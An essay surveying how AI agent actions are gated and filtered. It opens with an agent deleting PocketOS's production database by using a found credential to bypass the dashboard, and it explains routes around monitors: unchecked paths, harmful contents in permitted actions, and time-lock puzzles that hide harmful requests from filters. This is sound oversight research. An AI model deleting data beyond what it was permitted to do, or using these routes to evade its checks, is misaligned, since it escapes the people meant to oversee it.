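In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explains that a deletion requested through Railway's API, its interface for other programs, took effect at once and could not be undone, while a customer who deleted the same data from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

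Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. This adds a second chance to refuse, much like the publishing step in configuration 5, but with the opposite default. A staged release stays unpublished until the gate allows publication, whereas a pending deletion presumably goes ahead unless someone notices in time.

When an agent needs an action's result before it can continue, as when it fetches a web page, there is no later step at which the monitor could veto the action. As *Kairos* (2026) notes, the monitor has to decide before the agent sends the request.

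### Four assumptions about the running system

A supervisor's guarantee applies to a model of the system, and the model can be wrong. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, give the example of a machine that feeds a buffer with room for one part. The supervisor lets a new part in only after the previous one has left. If unloading fails, the supervisor still treats the buffer as empty and lets in another part, and the buffer overflows.

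Gu and Zhu prove that safety carries over from the model to the running system under four assumptions. They also show by example that each assumption is necessary. The fourth assumption, *complete mediation*, has two halves.

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The model matches the system at the start | The model begins with an approval that no human gave |
| The model and the system stay matched after every step | The gate mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes the staging database |
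| Every state the model accepts is really safe | The designer forgot to list credential leaks as forbidden |
| Complete mediation of actions: everything consequential that the agent does passes the gate first | The agent calls the deployment service directly |
| Complete mediation of events: the gate learns of every relevant outside event | An incident freezes releases, but nobody tells the gate, which then allows a release |

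To keep the model matched to the system, an allowed action has to take effect together with the gate's record of it, with no outside event in between. Configuration 5 depends on this. If publishing took ten minutes, an incident could occur halfway through, and the company would be back in configuration 4 despite having an extra button. The publishing step therefore has to be nearly instantaneous as well as refusable.

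Getting information about outside events to the gate is also difficult. The gate receives the result of every call it allowed, and a designer can make human approvals valid only if people enter them through the gate. But whoever or whatever detects an incident has to report it. The gate can stop and call a human when it receives an event that doesn't fit the model, but not when the event never reaches it. One remedy is for the gate to check for a freeze immediately before it allows a release.

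### Making sure that every action passes the gate

To force the agent's actions through the gate, Gu and Zhu rely on a sandbox, which restricts the agent's environment, and a trusted program that holds the credentials its tools need. According to Abdelwahab, the PocketOS agent found a credential itself, a long-lived access token on disk, and used it to call Railway's API directly, bypassing the dashboard.

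Placing the gate deeper in the system reduces the number of ways around it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, before the operating system carries them out. A tool-level gate must allow or refuse a whole command, whereas *AgentBouncer* can block one operation within the command and let the harmless ones continue.

Even a designer who builds the gate into the operating system can miss some paths. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes such a gate, and an early version of the work reported that the gate covered all 123 paths from the agent to the system. A later count found 59 paths, of which the gate covered 43. Ten of the other 16 needed no verdict because they only read data or touched nothing protected. The remaining six, which include fetching data and sending messages, reached protected resources without any check, and the author withdrew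 the claim of full coverage. Covering most paths is not enough for a veto, because a single open path to a forbidden act voids the guarantee against it.

### Permitted actions with harmful contents

Even if all four assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only which actions happen, in what order and how often. Gu and Zhu state that their supervisor doesn't judge what an action contains. The agent could release a patch with a hidden backdoor after passing the tests and obtaining a real approval, or put a password in a message it is allowed to send. A separate check on each action's details would have to catch these. Gu and Zhu include such a check in their design but don't analyse it.

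Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, built a check of this kind, which compares details such as the recipient, file or web address with what the user asked for. On a synthetic benchmark of 200 attacks, 50.5% succeeded against a check that looked only at where each detail came from, and 12.0% succeeded against the new check. The benchmark supplied correct labels for the user's intent, so the results may be worse in practice. Every attack that still succeeded had changed the content of a message or file. A gate can compare a recipient with the one the user named, but a user who asks for a message usually hasn't specified every sentence in it.

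## How a checker's mistakes turn into risk

A program can add up transfers without error, but applying Ray's rule against emailing personal information outside an approved list takes judgement, and any checker will sometimes judge wrongly. This limits what a designer can guarantee. If the gate on the transfer cap is correct, a designer can prove that no supplier receives more than €1,000 in a day in any run, whatever the assistant proposes. For the email rule, a designer can usually prove only a bound on average, for example that at most 5% of runs contain a forbidden email, and this bound holds only if future proposals resemble the ones in the designer's data. Many published figures are weaker still, because they only measure how a checker did on one test and don't guarantee how it will do on the next. Ray uses the word "certified" for both proofs and average bounds, so anyone offered a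 certified gate should ask which one is meant.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Most checkers for such rules give each proposal a score, and the gate blocks every proposal that scores at or above some threshold. Suppose a checker sorts proposals into four levels of suspicion.

| Level | Share of harmful proposals | Share of harmless proposals | Miss rate if the gate blocks this level and above | False-block rate |
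|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| 3 | 30% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 20% | 2% | 30% |
| 1 | 2% | 70% | 0% | 100% |

Blocking level 4 stops 60% of the harmful proposals and only 2% of the harmless ones. The ratio of harmful to harmless proposals falls with each level below that, and blocking the lowest level stops 2% of the harmful proposals and 70% of the harmless ones. A designer with a limit on false blocks should therefore start at the top level and work down. Any rule that skips level 3 to block part of level 2 could stop more harmful proposals, with the same number of false blocks, by blocking level 3 proposals instead.

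This is the idea behind the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, a statistical result from 1933. The rule with the fewest false blocks for a given limit on the miss rate ranks proposals by how much more likely their features are in a harmful proposal than in a harmless one. It then blocks from the top of the ranking until the miss rate is down to the limit. The gate can reach a point between two rows of the table by blocking a random fraction of the proposals at one level. For example, blocking half of those at level 2 gives a miss rate of 6% and a false-block rate of 20%. The best achievable pairs of miss rate and false-block rate form a curve called the *frontier*.

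Ray's Theorem 2 applies the lemma to gates, showing that no rule, combination of checkers or software wrapper that uses the same information can beat the frontier. "Information" here means everything the gate can use before the action runs, which may be more than a checker's score reflects. A second checker that reads the same text can therefore improve on the first, but the two together can't beat the best possible reading of that text. If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful proposals and falsely block 5% of harmless ones, a gate that blocks whenever either objects will miss between 0% and 10% of harmful proposals and falsely block between 5% and 10% of harmless ones. Multiplying the miss rates to get 1% is correct only if the checkers' misses are independent, which is doubtful for two language models trained on similar text.

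Better information can move the frontier. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A checker that sees only the call can do no better than chance at telling which case in a pair is unauthorized. Given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs correctly 97% of the time, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56% and a half-billion-parameter model scored 50%, so the extra information helped only checkers able to use it.

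A checker that rarely flags harmless instructions can miss many harmful ones. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested models that screen instructions to robots, including some that only imply harm. With thresholds that flagged one or two of 71 harmless instructions, between 50% and 90% of the runs with implied harm got through, depending on the model. With thresholds that flagged seven, between 13% and 62% got through. These numbers are rough because each threshold that allows only one or two false alarms depends on one or two unusual harmless instructions.

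A checker's miss rate means little without its false-alarm rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared monitors that read a model's internal states with the model's own tendency to refuse, and found that the monitors did no better at the same false-alarm rate.

### Small miss rates over a long task

Suppose each proposal is harmful with probability $q$, and the gate misses a harmful proposal with probability $m$. At each step, a harmful action gets through with probability $qm$. The chance that at least one gets through in $H$ steps is

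$$R = 1-(1-qm)^H.$$

The table assumes that 1% of proposals are harmful. Its top row uses the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's permission classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for.

| Miss rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.7% | 16% | 82% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

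A gate that stops 99% of harmful proposals would still let at least one through in almost a tenth of the longest tasks. The 82% is also imprecise because it rests on a sample of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even if the assumed 1% rate of harmful proposals is right, the risk over 1,000 steps could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 95%.

The formula assumes that steps are independent. Whether one proposal is harmful must not affect whether the next one is, the checker's mistakes must be unrelated to each other, and the gate's decisions must not affect later proposals. In practice, a refusal often does affect them. Mistakes probably cluster too, because a checker that overlooks one kind of harm will tend to overlook it again. In an extreme case, the checker might miss every harmful proposal in 17% of tasks and none in the rest. The average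 would still be 1.7 misses per 1,000-step task, but only 17% of tasks would contain any, with about ten in each. If harmful proposals also cluster, the risk could be lower still. A per-step risk of 0.17% is by itself compatible with a per-task risk anywhere from 0.17% to 100%.

### Setting the threshold from known violations

*Conformal calibration* gives a bound without assuming that mistakes are independent. The designer collects $n$ proposals known to break the rule, has the checker score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate $\varepsilon$, the threshold is the score in position

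$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\varepsilon \rfloor,$$

and the gate blocks everything at or above it. With 99 violations and a target of 5%, $k$ is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

The argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that a future violation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking once it joins the 99 known ones. It then has 100 possible places and gets past the gate only if it lands in the lowest five, which happens at most 5% of the time. A poor checker also meets this target, but with more false blocks.

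To cover a task of $H$ steps, Ray divides the target by $H$. This works because the chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, however the mistakes are related. But the division greatly increases the amount of data required. A 5% target requires at least 19 known violations for a single step and 19,999 for 1,000 steps. With fewer, $k$ is zero, no threshold is safe enough, and the gate has to block everything. Alternatively, Ray calibrates on whole tasks, counting a task as failed if any violation in it passes. This removes the division by $H$, but future tasks as a whole must then be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

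The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over future violations. If many designers each calibrated a gate on 99 violations, about 45% of the gates would have a true miss rate above 5%, and the lower rates of the others would bring the average down to 5%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) contrasts this guarantee with a stronger one that holds with high probability for the particular gate a designer has calibrated. The stronger guarantee requires a more cautious threshold and usually more data. To be 95% sure of a miss rate below 5%, a designer with 99 violations would have to set the threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest, and a designer with fewer than 59 could not set one at all. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims for the stronger guarantee with checkers that give no usable score, by varying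 the checker's instructions instead of a threshold.

The guarantee also depends on what the designer counts. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, limits the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and still run. If only 1% of proposals are harmful, a gate that allowed everything would meet a 1% limit. Ray's bound limits the share of violations that pass, so it can't be met this way. But an average over all violations may hide a kind of violation that the checker nearly always misses. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore gives each kind of field in a tool call its own threshold and risk limit, and pools high-risk kinds that it can't certify separately.

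If deployment differs from calibration, the bound no longer applies. Violations recorded last year provide no guarantee for a tool the company adds this year, or for proposals that someone has disguised. Ray proves that if disguise can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ per step, it adds at most $H\eta$ to the risk of a task of $H$ steps. Over 1,000 steps, an $\eta$ of 0.1% allows the added risk to reach 100%, which makes the bound worthless. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related technique that makes no assumption about how the data arise, but its guarantee covers long-run risk and doesn't limit how bad any particular stretch could be.

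### What calibration cost in Ray's tests

Ray tried single-step calibration with 23 *judges*, models that score how likely something is to break a rule. The dataset contained 132 short instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark: 97 harmless user requests and 35 malicious goals. The judges saw only the instructions, not the tool calls or history that a deployed gate would also see. Ray repeatedly split the dataset in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other.

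At a target of 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything. Even a perfect judge would have had to, because half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, and this target requires at least 19. The result therefore can't be used to assess the judges' quality.

With a target miss rate of 10%, the threshold was the lowest score of any violation in the calibration half, so a single malicious goal that looked innocent could lower it. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless items (uncertainty interval 66% to 90%). With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper end of the uncertainty interval was 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that it had met the target. Across the 92 combinations of four targets and 23 judges, the gate blocked everything in 24, and the upper end of the miss rate's uncertainty interval was within the target in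 only 26.

On an easier set of 60 tool calls that Ray put together, a different judge with 7 billion parameters met the 10% target while blocking only 3% of harmless calls. A judge with half a billion parameters, barely better than chance, had to block every harmless call to meet it. The share of harmless calls a judge must block to be certified evidently varies a great deal with the judge and the material, and 35 violations are too few to estimate it for a deployed agent.

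### A Bayesian bound on harm

Calibration requires examples of known violations, which nobody has for rare or unprecedented harms. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using competing theories of how the world works to estimate the risk of each action, and rejecting the action if a cautious estimate is too high.

The theories are like a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' predictions can go wrong if that member is in the minority. Suppose the evidence gives three theories probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they put the chance that an action causes harm at 1%, 5% and 80%. The average is about 2%, so a gate with a 10% threshold allows the action, even though the chance of harm is 80% if the third theory is true. Using the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but some theory can always be found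 that predicts catastrophe, so the method considers only theories that are still plausible.

To decide which ones those are, rank the theories from most to least probable given the data. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Call the resulting set $I_\alpha$, and let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, with *prior* probability $P(\tau^*)$ before any data. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

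$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in I_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

for every action $x$ at every step.

The proof works because data generated by the true theory seldom count heavily against it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's probability never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$. Since $\delta P(\tau^*)$ is more than $\alpha$ and the combined probability of any group of theories is at most one, the true theory then always stays in the set. The highest estimate in the set is therefore at least as high as the true one. Because this holds at all steps at once, the chance that the bound fails doesn't grow with the length of the task, whereas it does for a checker whose mistakes are independent.

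The paper also gives a version for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, the checker needs to consult only the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. However, the result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent because they depend on its earlier actions.

Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. They also assume that someone has specified what counts as harm and that a computer can calculate the probabilities, though for realistic theories it can only approximate them. Even if all this holds, nobody knows the true theory's starting probability, $P(\tau^*)$, so the designer has to guess how small $\alpha$ must be. If the true theory starts at 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, then $\alpha$ must be below 0.05%, and a theory with one chance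 in 2,000 of being right can be enough to block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. They ran 10,000 games per setting, each lasting at most 25 turns. With a small $\alpha$, the gate rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With $\alpha$ near one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a gate that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

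Even a gate that knew the true theory often let the machine explode when the rejection threshold was 10%. The threshold applied to each action separately, so risk could accumulate over many actions even though the gate knew each one's risk exactly. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%.

### LawZero's guardrail

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and others developed the proposal into "Scientist AI", a system meant to predict without pursuing goals of its own. The same year, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is building it. According to the Irish Examiner's *Computer scientist to develop 'honest' AI that will spot rogue systems*, the plan was for Scientist AI to predict the probability that another agent's action would cause harm, and to block the action if the probability exceeded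 a threshold.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalises the rule for the system's own answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would multiply the predicted odds of harm by a set factor or more, compared with withholding it. This rule uses the predictor's overall estimate, whereas the 2024 bound uses the most cautious plausible theory, so the guardrail's caution depends on the choice of threshold.

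The guardrail would be useless if the predictor had hidden goals and understated harm in order to advance them. The paper's main theorem addresses this danger. Call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of harm beyond an acceptable limit. Then

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \cdot R,$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar error, and $C$ limits how much training can increase that share. The authors argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would take coordinated mistakes across many queries, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about. These are arguments, not measurements. The theorem itself follows in a few lines once $C$ is assumed to exist, and the paper acknowledges that neither number can be computed directly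 in practice.

The theorem also measures harm by what the available data support, so it does not cover hazards that an honest predictor fails to foresee. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

Here too, many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large effect, as Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 paper, so they have to assume separately that the total stays within the limit. If 1,000 releases each raised the odds of harm by 1% and the effects multiplied, the odds would grow about 21,000-fold, from one in a million to about one in fifty. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases, much as Ray divides the target by the number of steps, but leave the details to future work.

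*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes a related Bayesian approach in which the agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty signals risk. The paper proves that the agent's own policy won't trigger any given event that is simple to describe before a mentor has done so. This avoids estimating the probability of harm, but it requires a mentor who can take over, and a version that a computer could run remains future work. Scientist AI is also at an early stage. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation from NVIDIA of computing resources that LawZero needs to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

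## When no efficient checker can tell harmful from harmless

Ray's frontier is the best a gate could do with the information it has, but reaching it may take more computation than any practical gate can perform. A text can contain everything needed to show that it is harmful and still look harmless to every checker that must answer in a reasonable time. Ball and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that this can happen to filters on a language model's prompts and to filters on its answers.

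### Requests locked in a puzzle

The proofs use *time-lock puzzles*, which are locked messages that take little time to write but a long, preset amount of computation to open. Extra processors hardly speed up the opening, because each step needs the result of the one before.

Theorem 1 concerns a filter that accepts or rejects each prompt before it reaches the model. The filter's designer may query the model as often as they like during training, but the filter has no access to its internals. By the theorem, for any model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an altered model and a source of prompts that make it behave harmfully. No filter running much faster than the altered model can tell these harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

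A suitably prepared locked message looks like random digits to anyone without time to open it. Innocent prompts also contain randomness, since people can ask for many things in many ways. A locked request can therefore replace the randomness in an innocent-looking prompt without changing how such prompts look overall. The altered model has time to open the request, but the filter doesn't. The altered model behaves exactly like the original on almost all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose it.

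Let $\delta$ be the most by which a fast filter's block rate on the harmful prompts can exceed its block rate on the innocent ones. If its miss rate is $m$ and its false-block rate is $f$, then $(1-m)-f \le \delta$, or

$$m + f \ge 1 - \delta.$$

As the puzzle's key gets longer, $\delta$ shrinks towards zero, and the frontier approaches that of random guessing. A filter that blocks 5% of innocent prompts then misses about 95% of these harmful ones. Calibrating the threshold on known examples can still hold the miss rate to 5%, but only by blocking about 95% of innocent prompts. Running many fast checkers side by side doesn't help either, because the puzzle limits how many steps a filter can take one after another, not its total work (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026, *Lecture 18*, notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, who co-wrote the paper).

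If the puzzle takes $t$ steps, the formal theorem covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, for some unspecified $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters taking well under a million steps, but not a filter with 1% of the model's computation, which could take ten billion. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that spending on safety "must match or exceed" spending on capability, which is more than the theorem establishes.

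Further theorems in both versions do cover filters that have more time than the model. If the altered model shares a secret key with the person writing the harmful prompts, such a filter still can't recognise those prompts, as long as it doesn't have enough time to break the encryption.

### Outputs that turn harmful later

One might expect an output filter to do better, because it sees the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, but they are interested in cases where it is not, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients.

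According to their Theorem 4, for every model there is a second, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure but which no efficient filter can tell from the first model's outputs. This holds even for a filter that runs longer than the second model, because that model can quickly write a locked message that neither has time to open. The harm comes when something in the outside world that has more time opens the message.

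The proof constructs the measure of harm along with the model, so it shows that some kind of harm can escape every efficient output filter, but not that biased business plans do. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that a program can check exactly, such as the €1,000 transfer cap. Ball and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in the 2026 version, that the only way to judge an output's harm is ultimately to execute it in the world. Where that is true, a veto is useless, because the overseer has to decide before the output takes effect.

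They also apply the theorem to Scientist AI, the proposed predictor that would block another system's dangerous actions, and argue that even a predictor more powerful than the system it guards may miss some dangerous outputs. But a predictor that can't tell certain outputs apart may still detect this limitation. An honest one would give those outputs the same estimated risk, so the guardrail would have to release all of them or none.

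### From constructed models to deployed ones

These results prove that such models exist, but not that any company has deployed one. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe the malicious model as a newly built wrapper around an honest one, and point out that the theorem doesn't make an arbitrary deployed model exploitable. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore too strong.

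Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly foreshadowed real ones. Their example is Ethereum, a platform for programs that hold and transfer money, where in 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had seemed a theoretical edge case. The precedent is a reason to take odd constructions seriously, but it is weaker as evidence about language models. The Ethereum flaw was already in running software, whereas someone would have to build the altered model, or training would have to produce something like it by accident. The 2026 version adds small tests in which real filters missed more harmful prompts when recognising the harm took extra computation. This fits the theory, though the tested models contained no time-lock puzzles.

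A better argument in the 2026 version by Ball and colleagues concerns who runs the filter. An outside body, such as a regulator, may need one filter that works on every company's model, including models from companies it doesn't trust. A single counterexample is enough to rule that out. But a company that trained its own model, and knows how it was trained, needs a filter only for that model.

A designer can also avoid Theorem 1's assumptions by using a filter as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald object that such a filter could replace the untrusted model, and that making it trustworthy is just as hard. Neither objection is decisive, because a model that only answers "allow" or "block" can do less damage than one holding the company's credentials, so a company might reasonably trust it in the smaller role. However, every request needs roughly twice the computation, and Theorem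 4 still applies to outputs whose harm is hard to judge.

Another option is to monitor the model's internal activations. The altered model has to unlock a locked request before acting on it, and a monitor might then find the request without solving the puzzle, though its designers would have to know where to look. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to a model's internals, but they don't prove that access is sufficient.

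Narrowing the task may be the most practical remedy. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify even if alignment in general is hard to verify. Theorem 1 requires innocent prompts with enough variety to hide a puzzle. A payment form with ten suppliers and any amount up to €1,000, to the cent, allows about a million requests, or 20 bits, while the large number inside a secure puzzle takes thousands of bits. Adding a free-text box to the form would remove this protection.

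### Filters that may rewrite the prompt

If a filter could reword every prompt, it would scramble a message hidden in the wording, and the proof of Theorem 1 would fail. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate result, Theorem 5, for such mitigation filters.

This proof uses *watermarks*, hidden statistical patterns in generated text that only someone with the key can detect. It assumes that a watermark survives every edit of a certain kind, such as swapping words for synonyms. The altered model can then produce something harmful whenever it detects the mark. A filter limited to such edits can't remove the mark, and it can't tell marked prompts from ordinary ones. If it accepts ordinary prompts, it also lets marked ones through with the mark intact.

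The informal statement of the result omits or plays down some of its conditions. The model and the prompt's author must share a secret key, and the watermark must withstand any edit the filter can make. No known watermark withstands all edits. A filter that reduced each prompt to a short standard summary might destroy the watermark, though it might also lose part of what the user wanted. The theorem covers only changes to prompts, although the paper's introduction also mentions changes to outputs.

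A filter that can't recognise harm therefore can't solve the problem by rewriting prompts. It can't identify which prompts need changing, so it has to change all of them, with no guarantee that the changes will remove the harm and keep the meaning.

### Factoring, 3-SAT and the puzzle's security

The main proofs rely on a puzzle that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. To solve it, start with a number $r$ and square it $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. The answer is

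$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n = pq$ is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

With $n = 77 = 7 \times 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the slow route is ten squarings modulo 77, which give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Anyone who can factor $n$ can solve the puzzle early by dividing $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then computing $2^4 = 16$. This shortcut saves far more work with a trillion squarings than with ten.

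The factoring records of 2026 affect how large $n$ must be, but the puzzle's author can choose a larger $n$, and the theorems concern what happens as the numbers grow. Breaking the assumption by factoring would take a method whose running time grows no faster than polynomially with the number of digits. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't provide one. It showed that the logic problem 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time, but the best factoring methods were already faster than exponential, and the puzzle never required factoring to take exponential time. A proof that P equals NP would make every such puzzle easy, but that question remains open.

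Cryptographers have kept using the assumption that repeated squaring is difficult. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (November 2026) takes it as a premise for some of its results, which shows continued confidence in the assumption but does not test it.

A large quantum computer would break the 1996 puzzle. Ball and colleagues point to alternatives based on lattices, mathematical structures that may resist quantum attack. Some alternatives are slow to write, however. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) mentions one whose writing time grows with the square root of its solving time, so a million-step puzzle would take roughly a thousand steps to write. The detailed proof of Theorem 1 covers only repeated squaring. The main text of the 2026 version describes the adaptation to other puzzles as easy, but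 its appendix leaves the general case to future work.

### Does some harm always remain?

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) make a broader claim about ordinary models. Much safety training makes harmful answers rarer without making any of them impossible. For models trained this way, they propose that no filter limited to $q$ queries per prompt before selecting an output can reduce the share of harmful outputs below a positive number $c_q$, which is the same for all such filters.

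This can't be right for a veto-only overseer, which can bring the share to zero by refusing everything. The proposition makes sense only if the filter must return one of the answers it sampled. Even then, a perfect checker would fail only when every sample was harmful. If 40% of answers to a prompt are harmful and 16 are sampled independently, the chance that all 16 are harmful is about one in 2.3 million. A substantial floor therefore requires a checker that makes mistakes, or prompts to which nearly every answer is harmful. The supporting theorems, which have only proof sketches, show that limited filters fail for some models and some definitions of harm, but the proposition requires this for every model.

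Dutt and colleagues also ran an experiment with cybersecurity prompts and prompts from a public collection of unsafe requests. The filter sampled up to $q$ answers and returned the one with the lowest risk score, which was based mainly on keywords.

| Model | Harmful rate, 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
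| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Two other filters did slightly worse, and one with several layers of checks also failed to reach zero. The rates were still falling at 64 queries, the largest number tried, although Dutt and colleagues describe them as levelling off. For the largest model, the rate fell by an average of six percentage points with each fourfold increase up to 16 queries, but by only three from 16 to 64.

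The harm labels came from keywords and phrasing too, with no human review. Many of the outputs still labelled harmful combined technical guidance with disclaimers or an educational framing, where such labels are least reliable, so part of the apparent floor may consist of harmless answers. Dutt and colleagues treat the results as evidence of remaining risk in the settings they tested, not as definitive lower bounds. The filters also had to return an answer, so if every sampled answer to a prompt was harmful, they returned a harmful one, whereas a veto could have refused them all.

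## Filters on what chatbots read and write

Filters on commercial chatbots don't have to return an answer, unlike those in Dutt and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are among the best documented. Anthropic has published refusal rates, computing requirements and the results of organised attacks for two generations of them.

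### From a list of rules to a trained filter

The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, what the filter should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, list purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry as permitted. They consider the permitted items essential for keeping wrongful refusals down.

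Developers then turn the list into examples. A language model trained to help with anything writes requests on every topic in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software translates and rephrases these to make more examples, and another program adds simulated attacks. The developers also mix in harmless text from contractors. They then train a language model on the labelled examples to score new text. When a new danger appears, they can edit the list and repeat the process.

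The 2025 system had two such filters, one that scored the user's prompt and one that scored the chatbot's answer without access to the prompt. Sharma and colleagues capped the false-block rate on collections of harmless requests, then chose the combination of thresholds that stopped the most test attacks.

A filter that sees only the answer can't tell whether "Heat it gently for an hour, then filter it" comes from a soup recipe or from instructions for making a poison. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the separation between prompt and answer filters, so they replaced both with an *exchange classifier*. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the answer together with the prompt while the chatbot writes. In Ray's terms, the checker has more information, which can move the frontier. But a larger model had to read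 every answer, which increased the computation needed for filtering by half.

### A cheap check on everything, a stronger one on the rest

Few conversations have anything to do with weapons, so running a strong classifier on all of them wastes computation. The final 2026 system first applies a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the chatbot's activations, the numbers its own model computes as it writes. If $a_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$ (a token is a word or part of one), the probe's score is

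$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The activations exist anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two of Google's open models: a probe on the larger would take about 377,000 operations per token, while running the smaller as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

A single alarming word, such as the name of a poison in a crime novel, can push $z_t$ up for a moment. The system therefore uses a running average over recent tokens. If the average crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two,

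$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}},$$

and the gate blocks the exchange only if this score is too high as well. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. About 99% of the exchanges that alarmed the probe therefore passed the second check.

The probe's many false alarms are acceptable because each one uses a little extra computing time and doesn't cause a refusal. But the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so the cascade misses at least as much as the probe does at its low threshold.

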